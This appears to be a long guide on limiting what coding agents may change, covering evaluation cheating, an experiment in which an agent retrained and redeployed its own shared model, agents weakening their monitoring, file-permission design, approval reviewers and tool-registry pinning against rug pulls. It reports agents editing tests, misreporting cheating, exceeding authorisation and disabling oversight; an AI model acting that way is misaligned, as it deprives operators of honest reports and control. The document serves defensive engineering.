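The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it tried on its cybersecurity evaluations attempted to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of test runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (July 2026), which reported the results.

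AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model takes to achieve the goal. Editing a test or a scoring program would qualify, but so would many other actions, so the rate of test edits cannot exceed these figures. The figures also include failed attempts. A cybersecurity evaluation asks a model to find ways around barriers, which may lead it to try more forbidden routes than it would while repairing a debt report.

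Even the lower rate would matter to an operator who runs many tasks. At 7.8% per run, 50 independent runs would produce about four attempts on average, with a 98% chance of at least one. The operator would also learn little by asking the agent afterwards. According to Axios, models often failed to admit that they had cheated and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Yang and colleagues give a more direct figure on test files. Among the problems that their agents first failed and later solved with the improvement loop, the original agents had edited a test file on 81%. The figure covers only these problems, not all problems.

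Most of those edits were probably routine updates rather than attempts to cheat, since they could not raise the score on that benchmark. An operator who finds that an agent has changed a test therefore can't tell from the change alone whether the agent was updating the test, misunderstanding it or trying to bypass it.

The two measurements are hard to combine because AISI counts a wide range of forbidden actions, most of which may have nothing to do with tests, and Yang and colleagues count edits that may have been harmless. Together they suggest that edits to test files are common and that deliberate cheating of some kind is less common but far from rare. They don't give a rate for deliberate edits to tests in ordinary work. An operator can measure that rate with fairly little effort by comparing the test files before and after each task and having someone read the differences.

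### An agent that replaced its own model

An agent can also change the model that runs it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment in which a coding agent did this during routine maintenance.

The experiment used an open-weights model, which a company can download, run on its own computers and retrain. One copy of the model ran the coding agent. Another copy ran an application that turned plain requests into "kelp", a query language that the researchers had invented. For example, if a user asked it to "add rating minus 1.09 as a new column" in a table called `rows`, the application should have answered:

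```
kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)
```

At the start, the application answered none of the researchers' held-out kelp queries correctly. The agent and the application loaded their copies of the model from the same checkpoint, a file that stores a model's weights, so a new checkpoint would change both.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, changing weights or putting a new model into service. The agent had access to the application's code, some evaluation tools, the training programs, the weights and the deployment path for putting a new model into use.

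It could have left the model alone and changed the software around it, perhaps by adding a short guide to kelp to the application's prompt. Instead, it took these steps:

1. It identified the shared model as the source of the wrong answers.
2. It fine-tuned the model, which means that it adjusted the weights by training on further examples.
3. It replaced the old model with the new one, both for the application and for all future instances of itself.

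Training a model and deploying it are both normal engineering. People who run their own models often fine-tune them to teach them a new format, and a new model has to be deployed before anyone can use it. But nobody had decided that this agent should replace the model that other users and agents relied on. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but together they can produce a lasting change that no one separately authorised.

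### What made retraining more or less likely

The agent's surroundings strongly influenced whether it proposed fine-tuning. Agents were more likely to do so when they had access to training tools and model weights, and less likely when the researchers provided a clear way to fix the application itself.

The model's ability mattered too. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the project's files suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, from preparing examples to training the model and deploying it without breaking anything. Newer models will probably complete it more often, so an operator shouldn't count on the agent failing halfway.

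The experiment made retraining unusually attractive, because the model knew nothing about kelp and everything needed to retrain it was available. Many companies instead use a model that runs on its developer's computers, and their agents have no access to its weights. These agents might still be able to edit the setting that selects an application's model. That is a smaller change, since the operator can read the new setting and the developer has presumably tested the new model. But it can also affect every user at once.

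The findings suggest two inexpensive precautions for a company that runs its own model. It can deny agents that do ordinary maintenance access to training tools and the deployment path, and it can say in the task whether changing the model is allowed. A company that uses one model for several purposes can also give the coding agent a separate copy of the checkpoint, so that retraining the application's model doesn't change the agent.

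### Side effects of the new model

Irregular demonstrated that, as a side effect, the retrained model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. This might happen if an agent collected real customer requests as training examples and some contained names or passwords. Deleting the examples afterwards would not remove the information from the model's weights.

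After the retraining, the model also stopped refusing a kind of request that it had learned to refuse, possibly because examples for a task like kelp always show the model answering, which can weaken refusals in general. A learned refusal restrains the model much as a permission setting restrains the harness, so an agent that retrains its model can weaken oversight without opening any file that people would recognise as an oversight tool.

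Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model. These examples show what can go wrong, but an operator would need other evidence to estimate how often it does. Even so, a repair that fixes the reported fault and passes every kelp test could have either side effect.

### Why replacing a model goes further than editing a script

If the agent changes three lines of the table reader, a programmer can compare the two versions and usually work out what the change does. Comparing two versions of a model shows only changed numbers, possibly billions of them, and nobody can tell from these whether the new model will, for example, repeat a customer's password.

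The reviewer therefore has to rely on tests, which also work less well for a model. The table reader accepts only tables, and the company can test it on its collection of old ones, whereas a model accepts any text. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 requests, the operator needs about 30,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Targeted tests need fewer requests, but somebody has to think of them. A test for refusals is easy to write in advance, while a test for a leaked password requires knowing which password to look for.

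A company that has kept the old checkpoint can restore it, but any work that agents did with the altered model remains. If the company asks its coding agent to investigate the problem, that agent may also be running on the altered model. The old checkpoint or an unrelated model would be safer for that job.

Agents may eventually be able to change a model without a training program. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that improved by editing its own weights.

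Smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Removing the training tools would not prevent such edits if the agent could still write to the weights file.

Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may change the model and how the result is evaluated and approved. The second control is necessary even when the operator has asked for retraining, because training meant to teach a model about kelp may also change it in ways the operator didn't approve.

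### Whether better training would be enough

A developer could object that all of this comes from how companies train models, and that a well-trained agent would leave tests alone without being locked out of them. Some evidence supports this. Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat about 40% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's evaluations, so the rate is not fixed. In the loop that Yang and colleagues studied, a plain rule against editing test files was among the changes that brought large gains.

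Keeping agents away from tests also has drawbacks. An agent that finds a faulty test must wait for someone else to fix it. A fixed test can also hold back an agent that improves itself. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), argues that such an agent can become only as good as the test that scores it. Once the agent has learned everything the test can measure, its progress slows or stops.

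But better training itself depends on keeping the model's tests out of its control. If a model can edit its tests during training, tampering may earn the highest scores, and training will then reinforce the behaviour the developer wants to remove. The developer needs measuring tools that the model can't change, both to train a model that could be trusted with them and to check whether the training worked. Iacob's point is a reason to improve tests over time, but people or a separate system can do that without giving the agent control of its own score.

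Agents with good intentions can also make mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

A made-up example shows how an honest agent can damage its tests. Suppose 1,000 tests fail over a year, 950 because the program is wrong and 50 because the test is wrong. The agent never cheats. It recognises 90% of the wrong tests and mistakes only 2% of the correct ones for wrong.

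| | Number of tests | Tests the agent edits |
|---|---|---|
| The test is wrong | 50 | 45 |
| The test is right | 950 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 |

The agent fixes 45 wrong tests and makes 19 correct ones wrong, so about 30% of its edits do damage. The proportion is high because correct tests greatly outnumber wrong ones, which gives the agent many more chances to damage a test than to fix one. Each damaged test can then miss the same fault for years, since nobody has a reason to check it while it passes.

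If the agent can only propose these edits, somebody has to review 64 proposals in a year, a little more than one a week. The agent can keep working on the program while it waits for a review. Reviewing the proposals is a modest amount of work for most companies, and they still benefit from an agent that notices faulty tests, provided that the reviewer checks each proposal against the original requirement and not just the agent's explanation.

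The restriction only needs to cover tests that somebody uses to decide whether to accept the work. An agent often writes small tests to guide its own work, and it can rewrite or delete these freely as long as nobody else relies on them. In the debt report example, the agent may try the table reader on any number of invented tables, but the finance team should decide what the third-quarter figure ought to be.

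## Deciding which files an agent may write

Tests are one kind of file that an agent should not be free to change, and most projects contain several others. An operator can find them by going through the project before the agent starts and deciding whether the agent may change each file.

### Going through the files

The procedure has three steps:

1. List every file that affects what the agent runs. Besides the programs it calls, this includes the code and settings those programs load, scripts that start automatically, and the harness's own settings and logs.
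2. Note whose authority each file runs with and who else depends on it. A program's authority is what the computer allows it to do, which depends on the user account that starts it and on any sandbox around it.
3. Mark each file as writable, writable after approval, or read-only.

The table does this for the debt report. Suppose the agent runs in a sandbox with no network access, where it can write only to its own copy of the project and a temporary folder. A build server, a computer that tests new code automatically, can also publish the finished report.

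| File | Whose authority it runs with | Who else depends on it | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own table reader, in the temporary folder | The agent's | Nobody | Writable |
| The debt report program, in the agent's copy of the project | The agent's for now, the build server's after release | Readers of the report | Writable |
| The shared table-reading script | The finance team's | The monthly reports | Writable after approval |
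| The settings file that the shared script loads | The finance team's | The monthly reports | Writable after approval |
| The test of the third-quarter figure | The build server's | Whoever decides whether to publish | Read-only |
| The list of tests to run | The build server's | Whoever decides whether to publish | Read-only |
| A script that starts whenever a programmer saves a version of the code | The programmer's | Every programmer on the project | Read-only |
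| The harness's permission settings | The harness's | The operator | Read-only |

The agent can edit the debt report program freely because its edits stay in its own copy until a programmer reviews and releases them. The shared script has no such step, so any saved change affects the finance team's next report. If the company released the script the same way, the agent could edit a copy of that too, and a programmer would approve its edits at release.

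The script's settings file gets the same mark as the script because editing either can do the same damage, such as switching the monthly figures from billions to millions.

A read-only mark limits only the agent, which can still propose a correction for a person to make.

A list of protected files will probably miss something, so it is safer to start by making everything outside the agent's working folders read-only, then loosen the restrictions when they block legitimate work. Codex has a command that runs any program inside its sandbox without involving the agent, and on a Mac the command can log which actions the sandbox blocked. Folders need protection as well as files, because a new script with the same name as an existing command can run in its place.

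### The authority rule

The marks in the table follow from one rule. An agent should not be able to edit anything that runs with more authority than it has, or anything that sets the agent's permissions.

Suppose an agent edits the script that runs whenever a programmer saves a version of the code. It adds a line to delete old temporary files, but the line contains a mistake. When the agent tries the script, the sandbox limits the damage to the agent's own folders. When a programmer saves a version an hour later, the same line runs outside the sandbox, under the programmer's account, and can delete anything the programmer could.

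OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the Codex documentation, lists sensitive writes as those that change scripts, build steps, the commands that package installers run, shell startup files (which run whenever someone opens a terminal) and shared folders. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* has a similar warning about startup files and folders of executable programs.

The second half of the rule keeps the other limits in force, because an agent that can edit its permission settings can remove a read-only mark whenever it decides the mark is in its way. An agent may do this without bad intent. In one case, OpenAI's agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring.

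The rule should stop an agent from changing only the copy of the code that runs with more authority than the agent has. If it covered every copy, the agent couldn't write most useful software, since most code eventually runs with such authority. The rule is related to write-or-execute memory protection, but here a person or a trusted program has to approve the code before it moves from the writable place to the one where it runs.

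Protecting a tool also means protecting whatever the tool loads. A read-only test is little use if it reads the expected debt figure from a spreadsheet that the agent can edit. The operator therefore has to list what each protected file loads, then what those files load, and so on until the list stops growing.

For a test, this chain ends in a file that the agent must be able to edit, because a test has to run the program it checks. To protect the test, the operator can run the program as a separate process with no more authority than the agent, and pass only its output to the test. The program can then return a wrong figure, which the test should catch, but it can't change the expected figure or the recorded result.

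### What Codex, Claude Code and NanoClaw protect

Codex has one setting for what its commands can access and another for when it must ask first, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Course slides from UT Austin recommend configuring the two separately for any agent, so that the limit on access holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

In the default setup that OpenAI documented in June 2026, Codex can write to the current project and to temporary folders. Three folders inside the project are read-only, along with everything in them. The `.git` folder holds the project's saved versions and the scripts that run when someone saves a new one. The `.agents` and `.codex` folders hold instructions and settings for the agent. If `.git` is a pointer to a folder elsewhere, that folder is read-only too.

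A drawback of protecting `.git` is that the agent needs approval to save a version, because saving writes to that folder. OpenAI says `.agents` and `.codex` are protected when they exist. An operator who wants to be certain of that protection can create both folders, even empty ones, before the agent starts.

Codex's default settings leave the tests writable. Permission profiles, a newer system still in beta in July 2026, let an operator make any project folder read-only, so one extra line could protect the tests. A new profile should extend the built-in one for project work, which keeps `.codex` read-only unless the operator explicitly overrides that. The profiles don't combine with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still sets the old sandbox mode, Codex normally uses that mode instead of the profile, which would make the tests writable again.

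Claude Code protects a longer list. It includes `.git`, the settings of common code editors and package installers, shell startup files, the list of MCP servers, and most of Claude Code's own settings folder. What happens when the agent tries to write to one of these protected paths depends on the session's permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gave these rules in September 2026:

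| Mode | A write to a protected path |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of ordinary edits | The user decides |
| Planning | A second model decides if one is available, otherwise the user; allowed if the user has made bypass mode available |
| Auto | A second model decides |
| Don't ask | Refused |
| Bypass | Allowed |

A user can't approve these writes in advance with a rule in a settings file. In modes that prompt for approval, though, the user can approve all edits to the settings folder for the rest of the session.

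By November 2026, Anthropic had extended the list to several files that protected settings depend on. If a settings file is a link to another file, Claude Code protects the linked file too. It also protects any settings file the user named when starting the session. Some exceptions remain for the agent's own use, including its memory files, plans and scratch folders.

The November list also covers the folder for "mods" that Claude writes for its user. A mod is an extension that can approve tool calls. In a personal setup with no settings managed by an organisation, it can approve a call that one of the user's rules forbids. Mods should therefore be treated like permission settings, even when they are small programs that the agent wrote.

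Claude Code doesn't let a project's settings files start a session in auto or bypass mode. The files are copied along with the project, so someone other than the current user, or an agent in an earlier session, may have written them. If a file specifies bypass mode, the session starts in Manual mode. If it specifies auto mode, Claude Code uses its built-in default, even if the user's own settings specify a different one. That default is now auto mode for interactive sessions, so the session may start in auto mode anyway. An organisation can prevent this by turning off auto mode in its centrally managed settings.

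Ordinary test files are missing from Claude Code's list too. The second model is supposed to block edits that disable tests of security features, but according to Anthropic, ordinary file edits in the working folder don't reach it. A test of a debt figure isn't a security test anyway. So with both Codex and Claude Code, the operator has to add the table's two test rows by hand.

NanoClaw, a system that runs each agent in a container (a closed-off environment on the host computer), uses requests instead. According to its documentation, last updated in October 2026, an agent can freely edit its memory and standing instructions but can only read the container's configuration and the code that runs the agent.

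In NanoClaw, an agent can make two kinds of request: to install software packages or to add an MCP server. An administrator receives the details and the agent's reason. If the administrator approves, the host computer changes the configuration, rebuilds the container if necessary and restarts the agent. If the administrator rejects the request, they can add a short reason, which NanoClaw passes on to the agent. NanoClaw's stated reason for requiring approval is that hostile text an agent reads can prompt it to change its own settings.

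Because the host makes the change, the agent never needs write access to the configuration, and the administrator reads a short list of package names instead of an arbitrary command. If the agent needs a package for only one task, it can install it in its temporary workspace without asking.

The standing instructions are the weak point because they influence every later session, yet the agent can edit them without approval and NanoClaw keeps no history of the edits. An operator could put the folder that holds them under version control, so that a person can at least see what changed and reverse it.

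### Instructions, harness checks and the operating system

An operator can enforce a read-only mark by telling the model not to write to the file, by having the harness check each tool call, or by having the operating system refuse the write.

The easiest method is to tell the model which files it may write. Many projects contain a file of rules, called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that the agent reads at the start. Anthropic states that such instructions influence what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

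*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents. Three of them also worked on tasks that tempted them to do something forbidden, such as using part of a service marked as off limits. In 90 runs, the service sat behind a gate, a simple filter that used no model and that blocked and recorded forbidden requests. The agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of the 45 runs without the rules file and in 2 of the 45 with it. The gate blocked all of the forbidden requests.

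Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of another 45 runs, which had an unrelated file of the same length and no gate. The experiment can't show whether the rules file reduced the attempts, because the difference between 3 and 2 is far too small and, due to an error in Dhuri's script, the agents with the rules file never ran without the gate. The experiment does show that agents sometimes try forbidden actions and that a gate can stop them regardless of the model's output.

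The rules file also did some harm. It contained one rule to do exactly what the task required and another to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which the tasks didn't require. Codex followed the second rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's result comes from few projects and a single run of each, but an operator who adds a page of rules should check that the agent still does its normal work.

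Written rules are still necessary for limits that file permissions cannot express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules in people's `CLAUDE.md` files. An automatic classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and comparison with human judgments suggested that the true share was lower. For example, a path rule cannot enforce "Never commit secrets" because it checks only a file's location, not its contents.

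A check in the harness is firmer because nothing the model says can override it. But a harness checks tool calls, and an agent can reach a file in more than one way. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's file-editing tools and command line reach the same files through different layers, so a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Anthropic says a rule against editing a file covers the built-in editing tools and familiar commands such as `sed`, but not a Python script that opens the file directly.

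That gap matters most for agents that make their own tools. Suppose the agent writes a script that updates every file mentioning the old column number, and one of those files is the protected test. The harness receives only a command to run the script.

The operating system can close the gap because it checks each write as it happens, including writes by programs that the agent's commands start. Codex enforces its protected paths this way, and refuses to run a command if the computer can't enforce the chosen limits. Claude Code's equivalent sandbox covers only the command line, while the built-in editing tools rely on the harness's rules. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code also passes those rules to it, so one rule against editing the test folder covers both the command line and the editing tools.

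An operator should confirm that the sandbox is running. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting turns this failure into an error.

Operating-system limits also take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. These limits can keep an agent away from a test, but they can't allow good corrections while blocking bad ones, so files in the middle category need a reviewer.

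### Approval by a person or by a second model

People are poor at reviewing a long series of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

An experiment in the same report provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding exercise. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the second model that reviews actions in auto mode.

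| | Person approved | Person blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approved | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Model blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the model blocked 89%. A person checking everything the model approved would have caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

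The testers had less reason to be careful than most operators. They worked in a test environment where a mistake would not hurt them, and they didn't know that the study was about permission prompts. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the model that did better. People who review changes to their own company's files would probably do better than 13.6%, though they too are likely to do worse over a long session.

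Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to remove the limits. Anthropic reports that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule lets an agent run any script it writes.

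OpenAI's alternative also uses a second model. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions by Codex:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and nobody reviewed them.
- 720 needed approval, and the second model approved 713 of these.
- It refused 7. In 4 of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped to ask the user.

In a separate test, the second model refused 90.3% of made-up cases in which an agent went too far. This is close to Anthropic's 89%, although the two companies used different cases. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer is not a guarantee and doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox. If the table wrongly marks the tests folder as writable, Codex can edit the tests without any review, however good the reviewer is.

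OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the second model decides only on requests that would otherwise go to a person. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten refusals in the last 50 reviews. Without a limit like this, an agent could keep rewording a request until the reviewer approved it by mistake.

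A reviewer that misses about one harmful request in ten is useful for files where a mistake would do serious but reversible damage. If an agent proposed ten harmful edits in a year and the reviewer had an 89% chance of catching each one, there would be a 69% chance that at least one got through. An operator who couldn't accept that risk for a file should make it read-only. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

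Both kinds of reviewer make better decisions when they can see more than the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. The tool's code was compiled, so a reviewer couldn't easily read it. The other command updated a database and deleted three of its tables.

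The system in that paper runs a command in a sandbox and gives its reviewing model a short report of what changed. With the report, the model blocked both commands, and the agent then completed each task safely. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. Two cases are too few to show how often such surprises occur.

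The number of requests a person has to review matters as much as their content. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

In the debt report example, only the shared script and its settings file need approval, and the agent can propose both together at the end of the task. The finance team would see the changed lines, a list of the reports that use the script, and any old tables for which the new version gives a different answer.

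## Registries that fix, sign and version tools

When the finance team approves a repaired table reader, the approval applies to the code they reviewed. If someone later changes that code but keeps the tool's name, the agent will run the new code under the old approval. File permissions can prevent this on the company's own computers, but many supplied tools run on someone else's server, where the owner can replace the code at any time. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull, though an accidental change can do as much damage.

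A tool registry can keep each published version fixed and let the harness check which version it is about to use. Few registries do both yet.

### How often published tools change

The best figures come from *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official public registry of MCP servers. Kraishan downloaded every entry in August 2026, a total of 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. There were 8,900 servers with more than one version. Kraishan compared all 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions on three things the registry records: the server's description, the software packages it needs, and the web addresses of servers that run remotely.

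| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| A silent change | 3,612 | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change is silent here if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. The version number does change, so an operator can compare versions to see the difference, but nothing notifies the server's existing users.

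About nine in ten of the servers in that 40.6% had a rewritten description, which may mean only that the owner corrected a spelling mistake. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are a greater concern, because agents that look up the old name now send their data to another computer. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry gives no way to tell a routine move from a takeover.

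In another respect the census understates the problem, because it can't measure how often the tools themselves changed. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 records contains one. The owner of a remote server can also change its code without publishing a new version.

Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, probably because their owners were correcting a first attempt. An operator who approved such a server that morning could have been using a different version by the evening.

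Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. But only 56% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real, and careless developers may be more likely both to leave weaknesses and to make changes without notice. The scan found no tool descriptions with openly malicious instructions, though it would have missed disguised ones. Most changes an operator sees will therefore be made in good faith, and a good system has to handle them without much trouble while still stopping the rare attack.

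### A fixed entry, step by step

An early design for such a system is the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, or ETDI, a proposed extension to MCP. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe how a tool's owner would publish signed definitions and how the harness would check them. Suppose the company offers its table reader to agents through an MCP server:

1. **Publish.** The finance team writes a complete definition of the reader, version 1.0. It contains the name, the description, the input and output formats, and the permissions the tool needs, such as reading files in the finance folder.
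2. **Hash.** The harness can compute a content hash of this definition. With SHA-256, the usual method, the hash has 64 characters. If someone replaces "billions" with "millions" in the description, the hash becomes completely different.
3. **Sign.** The team signs the definition with a private key, a secret number that only it should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.
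4. **Pin.** The harness checks the signature and shows the operator the tool and its permissions. If the operator approves, the harness stores the version number, the hash and the permissions.
5. **Verify.** Before a later call, the harness gets the current definition, checks its signature again and compares it with what it stored.
6. **Ask again.** If something has changed, the harness asks the operator for a new approval.

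Bhatt and colleagues set out what should follow from each result:

| What the harness finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The signature is missing or wrong | Reject the tool, or hide it or show a warning |
| Same version, same hash | Keep the existing approval |
| Same version, different hash | Record possible tampering and ask again |
| Newer version | Ask again |
| Older version | Record a warning, then follow the operator's policy |

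An operator could sensibly be stricter in two of these cases. If a tool has a valid signature and the same version number but a different hash, somebody with the private key has signed two different texts under one number. ETDI requires a new version for every change, so the harness could refuse the tool without asking. The signatures on older versions also remain valid, so an attacker who controls the server can bring back a version with a known security flaw. The harness should therefore accept an older version only if the operator has chosen it.

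Bhatt and colleagues published working code but did not measure how well the system stops attacks or how many extra approvals it requires. The design is useful mainly because it shows what information a harness has to keep.

### What each check proves

Each of these checks establishes something quite narrow:

| Check | What it shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of the key signed exactly this text or file | The tool may be faulty or harmful, or a thief may have the key |
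| Hash of the definition | The model sees the text that the operator approved | The code behind the definition may have changed |
| Hash of the code | The same program file is about to run | Its libraries, settings or data may have changed |
| Version number | Which release the publisher says this is | The publisher may use one number for two releases |
| New approval | Somebody accepted the change | That person may not have looked closely |

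Signatures are the part of a registry that people most often misread. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature shows who published a file but not what the file does when it runs. The company's own table reader would have had a valid signature the whole time it was returning the wrong column.

A hash protects only the parts of a tool's definition that it includes. mcpseal, a small open-source program that blocks a tool when its definition changes, hashes the name, the description and the input format. If the finance team changed the units in the output format from billions to millions, the hash would stay the same. ETDI's hash also covers the output format.

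The most important gap is that a tool's owner can change the code on a remote server without changing the tool's definition. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate a rug pull with a made-up tool that changes a computer's wallpaper. After the user approves version 1.0, the owner changes the server code so that the tool also uploads financial documents. The definition and its hash would stay the same, so checking the hash would miss the attack. ETDI lets the owner include a hash of the tool's programming interface, but a tool can start uploading documents without changing its interface. Limiting which folders the tool can read would be a better defence.

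If the code runs on the operator's own computer, the harness can hash the code as well. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a registry for Python tools that records hashes of each tool's code and its dependencies. The registry recomputes the hashes at every call and stops the call if any of them differs. This takes little time for a script on the same machine, but the operator can't do it for a remote tool, because the server's owner controls both the code and any hash the server reports.

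### What MCP and its registry provide

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, from July 2026, leaves most of the work of fixing, signing and versioning tools to harnesses and outside programs. Its list of changes doesn't mention hashes, signatures or version numbers for tool definitions, but it does say that servers should identify themselves in every result, which helps with keeping records.

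Servers can send notices when their tools change, but the notices help only if the server is trustworthy, and some harnesses ignore them. A user reported in *MCP*, a post on the forum for the coding program Cursor, that Cursor's command-line version did not fetch the new tool list until the user restarted the session.

Developers have proposed that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers publish a hash for each tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004*, a design document from MCP Hangar, a project that plans to support it. In late October, it was not on MCP's list of accepted and final proposals. For skills, by contrast, an extension for delivering them through MCP is already final. Arcade's *skills over mcp explained* describes how the extension lists a SHA-256 hash and a size for every file, so that a harness can check the files before saving them. A server that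 generates skills while running can mark them as dynamic instead.

The official Model Context Protocol registry fixes some information. Under its rules, every publication needs its own version number, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. An entry must also name one exact version, not a range such as "any release of version 2". However, the registry is still a preview, and its operators warn that they may reset its data.

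The Model Context Protocol registry is also only a catalogue. According to the project, it doesn't host or run the servers' code, so the code at an address can change while the entry pointing to it stays fixed. For one type of downloadable package, the entry must include a SHA-256 hash of the file. The registry doesn't check that the hash is right, so the harness has to compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare the two.

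Other proposals would close more of these gaps. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, suggests signing every message between harness and server as well as the tool definitions. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, and has no official standing. Stanley, in *MCP security isn’t inevitable*, describes Microsoft's plans for a registry on Windows that would require signed code and declared permissions, and would limit silent changes to tools. Model Context Protocol's own security group has yet to settle the basic question in its charter of whether a change after approval is a matter of versioning, a reason for a new approval, or a security incident.

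Operators can now check whether a tool's definition has changed since they approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends that harnesses store hashes of approved definitions and require a new approval when the version changes. Some programs already do part of this. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, lists pinning as a feature of the security scanner MCP-Scan, and mcpseal stores its approved hashes in a file that the operator can keep with the project.

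The list of approved hashes has to be on a protected path, because an agent that can edit it can approve its own changes. The check should also block the call if it hits an error. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that sits between agents and MCP servers, requires every component to refuse requests when an error occurs.

### Testing behaviour with ProbeID

Since a hash can't cover code on a remote server, another approach is to test what the tool does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe a system that works like this:

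1. When the operator approves a tool, the system generates up to 512 inputs that fit the tool's input format. It sends them to the tool and stores the responses.
2. Before a later use, it secretly chooses some of these inputs, called probes, and sends them again.
3. It removes details that normally vary, such as the time, and compares each new response with the stored one. The distance d is 0 if they match and can be as high as 1 if they don't.
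4. It averages the distances. If the average is above a set limit, it refuses to use the tool.

For m probes, the average is

average distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

Finding a rare change with random probes takes many of them. If a new version of the table reader differs from the old one only on the 3% of the company's tables that have merged headings, 32 random tables have a 62% chance of including at least one of them. If the change affected half of all tables, five random tables would have an almost 97% chance of including an affected one.

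ProbeID can also choose between several tools with identical descriptions, when only one of them is genuine. It picks the one whose responses are closest to the stored ones, and refuses to choose if two are almost equally close. Chen and colleagues prove that the system picks correctly with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ)

N is the number of candidates, and γ is how much further, on average, each wrong tool's responses are from the stored ones than the right tool's are. The proof assumes that the right tool is among the candidates and that the probes are random and independent. The number of probes needed grows slowly as candidates are added but rises sharply as γ shrinks. With ten candidates, a γ of 0.5 and a 5% risk of error, 48 probes are enough. With 100 candidates, 67 are enough. If γ falls to 0.05, ten candidates require 4,794 probes.

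The researchers also tried the system with a working agent, on 16 tasks that used four MCP servers. They replaced the original tools with altered versions that had the same descriptions. To find the wrong values, they sent each of the agent's calls to the original tool as well and compared the results.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
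| Calls refused | None | 102 |
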